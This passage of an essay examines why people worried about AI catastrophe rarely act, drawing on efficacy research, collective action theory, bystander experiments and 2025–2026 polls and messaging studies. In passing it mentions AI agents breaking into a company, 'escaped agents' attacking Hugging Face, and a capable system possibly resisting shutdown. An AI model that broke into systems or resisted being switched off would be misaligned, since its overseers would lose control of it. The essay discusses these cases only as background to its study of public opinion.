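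In a 2016 study, Kathryn Doherty and Thomas Webler surveyed only people who were already alarmed about climate change. Those who took political action were more likely than those who didn't to believe that they could do it, that it worked and that others were doing it too. Since everyone in the study was alarmed, worry alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The television film *The Day After* was a rough test of what fear does when efficacy stays the same. The American network ABC broadcast it in November 1983, and it showed the results of a nuclear attack on Kansas. According to Fiske, people then thought about nuclear war more often and felt more hopeless about it, whether or not they had watched the film. But their sense of political influence didn't change, and there was no flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly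 for information. Rogers and Witte would have predicted this result, though Fiske notes that a single broadcast rarely leads to political action anyway.

Fear may also affect different people in opposite ways. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut study, found that frightening material made women more active on nuclear arms control and men less active. People's intentions to act depended on how far they denied the danger and how much power they felt they had over political events.

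Worry and hopelessness don't always go together either. Powell's master's thesis describes a 1986 study of American high-school seniors in which Diamond and Bachman separated frequent worry about the risk of nuclear war ("nuclear concern") from the expectation of annihilation ("nuclear despair"). The two had different patterns of response. Pollsters who ask only how concerned people are about AI could therefore miss those who have stopped worrying because they think the outcome is settled.

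Fiske didn't think inaction was necessarily irrational, and she warned against confusing the size of a disaster with a person's chance of preventing it. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she also pointed out that many of these reactions were typical of how citizens respond to other political issues.

### When partial success feels like failure

People can also feel ineffective when they aren't. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) argue in *Pseudoinefficacy* that people are less willing to help those they can when they know of others they can't, because knowing this spoils the good feeling of helping.

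In one experiment, 94 Swedish students who had just earned 70 kronor read an appeal from Save the Children. Students who read about one child offered an average of 26.5 kronor, while those who read about two children, only one of whom would get the money, offered 20.2.

In a larger experiment, 543 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would expect from helping a child. The average was 54.9 for a child shown alone, 50.8 for a child shown with one other who was beyond help, and 47.1 for a child shown with six such children. Individual ratings varied so much that a gap of 4 points between groups of this size could easily be chance. But people who rated all the versions gave lower ratings as the number of children beyond help grew, which is stronger evidence that the effect is real.

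The researchers think bad feelings carry over and weaken good ones. In another experiment, unpleasant pictures that had nothing to do with the children, such as a shark, also reduced the warm glow, but neutral shapes in a similar experiment did not. In the rule for when a person acts, a weaker warm glow lowers b, the reward of taking part, and may leave d unchanged. It's less clear how much this affects what people do, because Västfjäll and colleagues measured donations only in the first experiment.

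Suppose Farah persuades her member of Parliament to support strict rules for a British AI developer. She then reads that four foreign companies are carrying on as before, and her success feels worthless. Whether she is mistaken depends on where the danger comes from. If each of the five companies independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent, and stopping one company reduces it to about 3.9 per cent, which is a real achievement. But if the British company's engineers and customers simply move to its rivals, stopping it may achieve nothing. In the experiments, the children who couldn't be helped had no effect on what happened to the child who could, whereas the other AI companies may affect how much Farah's success achieves.

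### How powerless Americans feel about AI

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, expected AI to go on evolving and told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the same report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, thought AI would keep progressing quickly by itself and said that its speed didn't really bother her. Both expected AI to advance without them, but only Theusch sounded worried, so believing that AI is unstoppable doesn't show whether someone cares.

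In a survey Pew published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Feeling in control of AI in one's own life is different from feeling able to influence how AI is developed. Someone who can't stop her bank from using AI may still think voters could make AI companies meet safety standards, while someone who successfully avoids chatbots may feel helpless about superintelligence.

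Political scientists distinguish internal efficacy, the belief that one can understand and take part in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that the government will respond. Distrust of politicians mostly affects external efficacy. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Someone who trusts neither party may see no way to influence AI by voting.

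But distrust doesn't have to lead to resignation. The sociologist William Gamson argued in 1968 that people are readiest to mobilise when they distrust the government but believe they can influence it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher quoted in the AP report, expected no more from Democrats than from Republicans and complained of politicians, "You're all just sitting there." She may distrust politicians as much as Theusch does, but she didn't sound resigned, and she insisted that people had to try to do something to protect children and privacy.

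Competition with China gives people another reason to doubt that action would work. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead could reasonably doubt that an American pause would prevent a catastrophe.

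Pew Research Center also found that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Those people may oppose a pause because they want their country to win, even if they think a pause would make AI safer. Neither question covered whether AI development is inevitable. Most Americans still prefer caution to beating China, but that preference doesn't show that they expect caution to work.

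### Whether low efficacy explains inaction on AI

These polls suggest that many Americans feel powerless over AI, but they don't show that this is why so few act. To test that, pollsters would have to ask the same people how much influence they think they have, how worried they are and what they have done about AI. The link between efficacy and action on AI is mostly an inference from research on health, nuclear war and climate change.

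The health experiments provide the best evidence that efficacy statements have an effect, but they concern people who can protect themselves. The nuclear and climate studies concern political action against a shared danger, but they mostly show that active people feel effective, without showing whether the activity or the feeling came first.

Low efficacy might stop people from acting on AI in more than one way. Hannah stays at home because going to a meeting seems pointless, but she still believes AI is dangerous. In Witte's model, a frightened person who feels powerless controls her fear by denying the danger or avoiding thoughts of it. Most Americans accept that AI is dangerous, and avoidance doesn't seem widespread, so more of the public probably resembles Hannah than the person in Witte's model.

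Researchers could test this by showing some people good evidence that a real email campaign influenced lawmakers, and others equally good evidence that a different real campaign didn't. Both groups would then estimate the danger from AI and decide whether to send an email. If the discouraging evidence only reduced the number of emails, people would be behaving like Hannah. If it also made them think AI was less dangerous, that would support Witte.

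Encouraging news could also backfire. In a 2016 paper, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions made people less motivated to do more, partly because it made climate change seem less risky. A campaign that keeps announcing victories may convince supporters that their help works, or that someone else has already solved the problem.

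### When "I can't do anything" is an excuse

So far, this section has treated low perceived efficacy as a cause of inaction. But people could also believe they can't make a difference because they would rather not act. Suppose Ivan doesn't care about AI risk. He would make a better impression on a worried neighbour by calling the problem hopeless than by admitting that he isn't interested, and he might come to believe it himself.

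The economist Christine Exley found evidence of this kind of excuse in a 2016 study of charitable giving. Participants put a value on payments, to themselves and to a charity, that might not go through. When they didn't have to choose between their own money and the charity's, they reacted to both kinds of risk in much the same way. When helping the charity meant giving up money themselves, they became less willing to accept a risk that the charity would get nothing and more willing to accept risk in their own payments. If they had simply disliked uncertain donations, they should have disliked them equally in both situations.

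Someone considering whether to spend an evening on AI safety could do the same. The chance that her evening will help is small, which makes it a good excuse, and she may judge it to be even smaller because she would rather stay at home. Her low d would then partly result from a low V or a high c. She may still have some concern, since a person who felt no obligation to help would have less need of an excuse, at least when nobody was watching.

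Nothing in Theusch's remarks suggests that he was making an excuse, but a single interview can't rule it out. An experiment could be more informative. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they will have to decide whether to email a lawmaker, then ask everyone to estimate how much such an email would achieve. Both groups would be judging the same email, so if those who expected the request gave lower estimates on average, some of them would be using powerlessness as an excuse.

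## Collective action: why each person can have reason to leave it to others

Suppose Paula is worried about AI, makes no excuses and judges her own influence correctly. She may still have good reason to leave the problem to others. Everyone would gain if enough people made an effort, but each would gain slightly more by letting the rest do it. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account.

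### Olson's argument

Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it. Olson denied this for large groups. Applied to AI, his argument goes like this:

1. Safety from AI is a public good. If a law makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to get it passed.
2. In a country of millions, one person's effort hardly changes whether the law passes.
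3. The effort costs her something.
4. A self-interested person acts only if she expects to gain more than she spends.
5. So a self-interested person makes no effort, even if she wants the law.

Someone who enjoys a public good without helping to provide it is a free rider.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a letter to Congress takes Paula an hour, which she values at $25. It has a 1 in 100 million chance of securing a policy that cuts the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point. At $10 million a life, the policy would be worth $100,000 to her, and she would happily pay $25 for it. But her letter buys only a tiny chance of getting the policy, and that chance is worth a tenth of a cent. In nearly every case the letter changes nothing, and she ends up with one of these results:

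| | Enough others write | Too few others write |
|---|---|---|
| Paula writes | $99,975 | −$25 |
| Paula doesn't write | $100,000 | $0 |

She is $25 better off if she doesn't write, whatever the others do. The same is true of the other 340 million Americans. If they all reason this way, nobody writes, and each loses a policy worth 4,000 times what the letter would have cost.

Paula is a free rider in the ordinary sense only if she expects enough others to write. Dana, who is sure that nothing will stop the companies, isn't counting on anyone else's effort. Olson's argument applies to both of them, but they would give a pollster different reasons for doing nothing.

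Olson thought small groups could escape the problem, because one member might gain enough to pay for the good herself. If a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $10 billion, any one of them has reason to spend millions lobbying against it, even if the other four spend nothing. Large groups need compulsion, such as taxes, or rewards that go only to people who take part, such as a trade union's insurance scheme.

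Experiments suggest that people are less selfish than premise 4 implies. In a typical experiment, four players get 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains 1.6 tokens but the giver loses 0.6. Selfish players would give nothing. The economist John Ledyard reviewed such games in 1995 and found that players usually began by giving about half their tokens, and gave less as the game went on. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half of their 44 players gave more when others gave more, while about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. So most people may be willing to do their share if they think others will, although it is much easier to see that one's share matters in a group of four than in a large one.

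### Rational ignorance

Anthony Downs had already made a similar argument about knowledge in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning which candidate has the better policies takes time. The knowledge benefits a voter only if it changes her vote and her vote changes the result, which almost never happens. A self-interested voter therefore doesn't bother to learn, and economists call this rational ignorance.

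Suppose Paula would need ten hours to find out whether the policy would make AI safer. She would be spending $250 worth of her time to improve a letter worth a tenth of a cent to her. She would study cars for ten hours before buying one, because her choice determines which car she gets.

Rational ignorance could explain why only about half of American adults could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people. Downs accepted that people pick up some political information without effort, or because they enjoy it, so his theory can also fit the finding that most Americans followed news of the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. It predicts shallow knowledge, where someone hears that AI agents broke into a company, because it is a good story, but never finds out what a safety standard would require.

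The economist Bryan Caplan went further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). If Paula wrongly believes that a car is reliable, she pays for the repairs. But if she wrongly believes that AI is harmless, she is in almost the same danger as if she knew the truth, because her opinion hardly affects what happens. She can therefore believe whatever is most comfortable. On Caplan's account, someone could dismiss the danger without being especially frightened of it, because the mistake itself does her so little harm.

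### Voting for other people's sake

Olson thought his conclusion held even for unselfish people, because in a large group nobody would notice the difference one contribution made. But a difference too small to notice can still be worth a lot if it affects enough people. If Paula counts each of 340 million compatriots as much as herself, her letter is worth $340,000. If she counts each a thousandth as much, it is worth $340, still far more than an hour of her time. Writing is worthwhile as long as she counts each stranger at least about one 14,000th as much as herself.

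Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). According to Science News' *Counting how votes count*, they reasoned that as a country's population grows, the total benefit of electing the better candidate rises, while the chance that one vote decides the election falls. Voting can be rational if the benefit rises at least as fast as the chance falls.

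In a close election the two roughly cancel out. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 per cent. With n voters, there are about n/10 possible totals, so the chance that one vote decides the result is about 10/n. If half of a population of N votes, this comes to 20/N. Let B be how much better off each person would be under the better candidate, and α how much a stranger counts compared with oneself. The value of voting is then

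(20/N) × α × N × B = 20 × α × B

The population cancels out, so if B is $1,000 and α is a thousandth, a vote is worth $20 whatever the country's size. It is worth much less in an election that everyone knows will be one-sided.

Gelman (2008), in *Voting*, accepted that it is irrational to vote for a $300 tax cut. It isn't necessarily irrational to vote to help the country, so anyone who votes for rational reasons should be thinking of the benefits to society. Some evidence suggests that voters do. Around 1980, the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes depended more on how they thought the national economy was doing than on their own finances.

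The argument is weaker for letters, because there is no set number of letters that makes a law pass. Still, the 1 in 100 million chance in Paula's example isn't absurd. One estimate of ControlAI's work in Britain implies that each email had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning a parliamentarian's support. Nobody knows the chance that each new supporter would secure the policy, but if it were 1 in 50,000, an email would have a 1 in 100 million chance of securing it.

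Paula could also do good in other ways. In the example, her letter saves an average of 0.034 American lives, or one life for about every $735 worth of time. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the letter looks better. But if the letter's real chance of success is 1 in a billion, donating does more good. An altruist who works an extra hour and donates the $25 may therefore not be free riding, even if they do nothing about AI.

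### Tiny chances and vast stakes

Some people doubt that a 1 in 100 million chance could justify doing anything. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon thought people should treat any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it.

Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* that ignoring a one-in-a-million chance may be fine when only a few people are at risk, but not for an engineer designing a nuclear reactor. Buffon's rule also gives bad results when a whole population follows it. If each letter has an independent 1 in 100 million chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 million letters succeeds, but nobody following the rule would write one.

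Having no cut-off causes other problems. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for the low odds. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued that we must accept one of three uncomfortable options. We must be willing to risk almost anything for a tiny chance of a big enough prize, pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or have preferences that go round in circles.

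Paula's letter is not much like the mugging, because the 340 million people exist and her chance of success isn't wildly different from a voter's. In 2012, Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. But they based their figure on polls and past elections, whereas Paula's is a guess. Someone who compares ten causes using guesses will tend to choose whichever cause she has overrated most.

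She may also be wrong about whether the policy helps. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would cut the risk and a 40 per cent chance that it would raise it by the same amount, perhaps by putting a more reckless country in the lead. If she values each stranger a thousandth as much as herself, the letter is worth $68 instead of $340. If ten hours of reading would settle the question, she would know whether to write for or against the policy, and the letter would be worth $340 again. The reading would add $272 and cost $250, so it would barely be worth doing. Rational ignorance is therefore less of a problem for altruists, though ten hours of reading would settle very little about AI.

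Few people make these calculations, and their feelings may not match the result. 340 million lives count as about 18,000 on Slovic's flattening curve with a β of 0.5. The letter is then worth about $18, a little less than the hour it takes.

### Why politics neglects rare catastrophes

Some communities solve collective action problems. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for her work on how fishing villages and farmers kept shared waters and pastures from ruin for generations, without waiting for a government to step in. People who overfish can see their catches shrink, try a rule and tell whether it works.

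Nobody can learn from experience how to prevent human extinction. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource they share. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, summarises a lecture in which he said that societies can overcome the tragedy of the commons if experience teaches them to act together.

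Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, blamed the neglect of unprecedented disasters partly on psychic numbing and on the difficulty of imagining them. He added that the law deters them poorly. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has reason to be careful, but it can't pay for the end of the world, and nobody would be left to sue it. He thought the best case for precaution was that people can't learn from experience with such disasters, more than that the danger is uncertain. But he warned that a careless precaution could create a catastrophic risk of its own.

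Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more than experts about dangers people have lived through. AI doesn't clearly fit his prediction, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American voters rated its existential risks as more likely than experts did. If smaller accidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face come before a catastrophe, people can also learn from them, and governments can change the rules after each one. Wiener's argument applies best to a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

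### The smoke-filled room

A group can also fail to act because each member takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed this in an experiment published in 1968. According to CNM's psychology textbook, they asked people to complete a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

| Who was in the room | Smoke reported |
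|---|---|
| One student | 75% of the time |
| Three students | 38% of the time |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of the time |

If students in groups of three had behaved like those who were alone, at least one in the group should have reported the smoke 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Some of those who kept quiet had to open a window to breathe, according to Gizmodo's *Watch People Try to Act Cool in a Room Filling With Smoke*. There were only eight groups of three, but the differences are very large.

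The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what others think. Each student was alarmed but tried not to show it, and glanced at two others who were doing the same. Looking at other people is a sensible way to gather information, as Gizmodo points out, but it fails when they are pretending to be calm.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, found that people could also hold back from helping when they could not see one another. Students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently have an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to help when others could.

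Darley and Latané doubted that "apathy" was the right word for the students in their 1968 experiment who didn't report a staged seizure. Many of these students were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right, and personality tests hardly predicted who would help. People who leave AI to others may likewise be more upset than they look.

Real bystanders often do better than those in experiments. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three countries, in which someone intervened about 90 per cent of the time, and more often when more people were present. A street fight is unmistakable, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam, and the danger from AI is ambiguous in the same way. A crowd also has more people who might help. If five listeners each had a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure, at least one would do so 84 per cent of the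 time, almost as often as a single listener who felt fully responsible. But AI needs more than one person to raise the alarm. If passing a law takes 100,000 letters, and leaving it to others cuts each person's chance of writing by two-thirds, the number of letters also falls by two-thirds.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the smoke experiment to AI in 2017. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He noticed that people who ignore smoke will obey a fire alarm, although smoke is better evidence of a fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. He thought that people who hesitate at smoke fear embarrassment more than wasting their time, and that an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that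 everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, because people could always explain it away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence. Sceptics could say much the same when AlphaGo mastered the harder game of Go. He expected experts to still disagree shortly before AGI arrived.

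Yudkowsky suspected that experts also say what their audience expects. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He concluded that their earlier confidence had not come from a real forecast. However, they may just have needed time to think about a hard question.

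One reader objected that everyone can see smoke just as everyone can hear an alarm, and that people obey alarms because schools drilled them to as children. If so, governments could prepare for AI by agreeing in advance how to respond to particular test results or accidents.

In September 2026, the AI companies called for a slowdown. This was closer to a fire alarm than anything before it, but President Trump and some experts still disputed the danger, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. Most Americans are evidently willing to tell a pollster they are worried, but they may be too embarrassed to tell a neighbour.

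### What people think other people think

Silence about a shared worry can sustain itself. Suppose seven of ten colleagues who eat lunch together are worried about AI, and each would mention it if she thought most of the others were worried too. Because nobody has mentioned it, each of the seven assumes most of the others aren't worried, and says nothing.

Researchers have measured mistakes of this kind about climate change. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would. They conducted nearly 130,000 interviews in 125 countries, according to the study's website, IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Our World in Data reports that 69 per cent said they would give the money, but that people guessed on average that only 43 per cent would; the average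 guess was too low in every country.

The guesses may be more accurate than they look, because hypothetical bias probably inflated the promises and 43 per cent could be closer to the share who would really pay. This objection is weaker when the question is about worry. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found that 66 per cent of Americans worried about climate change, while the average guess was 43 per cent. People also tend to underestimate large shares on any subject by guessing closer to the middle, but that wouldn't take the average below half.

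Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think seems to change little. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and told some of them how many of their compatriots believed that humans cause climate change. Those who were told were no more willing to change how they lived, and at most slightly more willing to voice their opinion. Some earlier experiments found larger effects, but many used invented figures, which may have made the public sound more united than it was.

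We know of no comparable survey about AI risk. Worried people may well underestimate how many others are worried, particularly about extinction, which is awkward to bring up. But news outlets widely reported the autumn 2026 polls, and people who saw the results have less reason to think they are alone.

It is also unclear whether people would do more if they knew how many others cared. The players who gave more when others did suggest that they would, but free riders would do less. Before a 2016 democracy march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students to guess how many of their fellow students planned to go, then told a random group the real figure. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. A similar experiment on AI could tell people how many others are worried and, separately, how many have written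 to a lawmaker, then record whether they talk about the danger and whether they write. The first figure might get people talking. The second is tiny, so it could persuade would-be free riders that nobody else is doing the work.

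## Mobilisation: what has moved people from worry to action

Large protests are rare but do happen, which is puzzling if each person has good reason to let others deal with a danger. Researchers have studied how the people who join them differ from those who stay at home.

### What predicts protest

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 results from earlier research and examined three predictors of whether people take part in collective action: a sense that their group is suffering an injustice, identification with that group, and a belief that the group can change things by acting together.

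| Predictor | Average correlation with collective action | Variation it accounts for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | 0.38 | 14% |
| Injustice | 0.35 | 12% |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 12% |

These are medium-sized effects, and each predictor was still linked to action with the other two held constant. Anger about an injustice predicted action better than a calm judgment that something was unfair. Many of the studies measured only what people said they were willing to do, so the correlations with real protest may be lower.

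Perceived injustice and efficacy predicted action better when the grievance came from a particular decision, such as a plan to build something, than when it came from a lasting disadvantage, such as discrimination. People can fight a decision before it takes effect, and they know who made it.

Extinction from AI doesn't fit this pattern well. It would harm everyone, and few people go to meetings because they identify with humanity as a whole. Campaigners can still present it as an injustice. "Five companies are gambling with your children's lives and never asked you" gives people someone to be angry with, while "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill us" sounds like a misfortune. In the rule for when a person acts, anger and belonging mostly raise b, the reward of taking part.

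A later study, described in Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026), found that moral conviction also drove people towards both everyday activism and more radical action, especially if they thought others shared their values. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, lists five ingredients of a successful movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025). The list starts with grievances but includes resources and political opportunity, which individual worry cannot supply.

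### The argument for leading with present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument against campaigning on extinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause extinction, want the public to help prevent it, and think only public pressure is likely to bring strong regulation. But they think warnings of extinction won't create that pressure, for three psychological reasons.

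The first is that people avoid reminders of death. This claim relies on terror management theory, and 17 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results.

The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities double in four months, someone who expects the same amount of progress every four months will predict a fourfold improvement after a year and a tenfold one after three. If the abilities keep doubling, the improvement will be eightfold after a year and 512-fold after three. To someone expecting steady progress, a forecast of dangerous AI within three years sounds like science fiction.

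The third mechanism is the self-reference effect, which means that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Parents can relate more easily to a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

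They also present Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose as news spread about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

The search data is weak evidence that warnings of extinction failed. Google scales the results to the highest point on the graph, so one large spike in searches for "AI suicide" makes everything else look close to zero. Most people who want AI regulated have no reason to search for "AI regulation" either. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call the data illustrative.

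In a more direct test in October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

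A test of this kind ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works, because it would produce a ranking whether all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. It also relies on people's predictions of what would move them. And a movement doesn't need to move the average person. If a message persuades one person in 100 to give up her evenings and has no effect on the rest, it will do badly in the test but may still build a movement.

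People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless propose starting with jobs and children, then turning public anger into rules that would also protect against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause, "the environment". They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even a mandatory safety test may not help much with alignment, since testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't reveal whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. But a regulator that can already require the first test would find it easier to add the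 second.

### The argument for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often". He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they will treat the belief that AI might kill everyone as shameful if she sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats the danger as obvious.

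This fits the smoke-filled room experiment, where each student took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A campaigner who believes AI could cause extinction but talks only about jobs may unintentionally reassure her audience in the same way.

People can support precautions without accepting the whole warning about AI. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

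ControlAI offers the best evidence that plain warnings can work. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, in which she aimed to be direct about the danger. According to the group, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and more than 110 had done so by early 2026. Eleven MPs from three parties later sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

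These results show that talk of extinction doesn't automatically put lawmakers off. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be interested, and nobody briefed a similar group about jobs for comparison. The public response is weaker. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them British, and the British subscribers have sent just over 10,000 emails. So at most about one in five British subscribers has written, even though they were all interested enough to sign up.

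Campaigners could also reply that they have only recently tried to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. By April 2026, ControlAI and others were paying popular video creators to cover it, and one ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* had 1.8 million views. Trippenbach and colleagues treat three years of headlines about extinction as a fair trial of the message, but those headlines mostly described the danger without giving people anything to do about it. Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings work better when they include something useful to do.

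### What happened in 2026

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* came out in November 2025. It looks largely right about the size of the public response, since protests about extinction stayed small even after the attack on Hugging Face. Opposition to AI grew over other issues. By April, IPPR, a British think tank, saw a growing coalition that included copyright disputes, children's safety, a movement called QuitGPT and protests over extreme risks.

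The evidence gives less support to the paper's explanation. Most Americans said they were following the news instead of avoiding it, and they didn't become less worried. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that agrees with the paper's strategy, claims that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that it stayed at about 60 per cent, and the Reuters/Ipsos polls of 2025 and 2026 also show a level trend.

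The attack on Hugging Face may also have weakened the third barrier, because campaigners could now describe something that had happened. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with men and women on both sides. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the escaped agents, and ended with future catastrophes. So campaigners may not have to leave extinction out, as long as they don't begin with it. But the groups were small, and the firm measured their reactions without asking them to sign anything.

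### An evening at Harvard

Soares presented the plain message to about 180 people at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

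| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

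The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even before the talk their typical estimate was about ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Only half of the people at the talk appear in its survey results, and some may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, who was also running the survey.

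The study shows that some people can listen to an hour of argument about extinction without becoming defensive, but it didn't measure whether any of them acted afterwards. By the rule for when a person acts, the talk alone shouldn't have made much difference. It raised the average estimate by only about an eighth, and even doubling Hannah's estimate wouldn't have got her to a meeting. A speaker who wanted to get her to attend would have done better to spend the last ten minutes on what a meeting could achieve.

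### Experiments that gave people something to do

Few experiments have tested whether messages about AI risk lead to action. Social Change Lab pointed out this gap in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and planned to test different warnings and count who signed a petition or joined a campaign. In March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then scored each harm by how willing it made them to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the main results.

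| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

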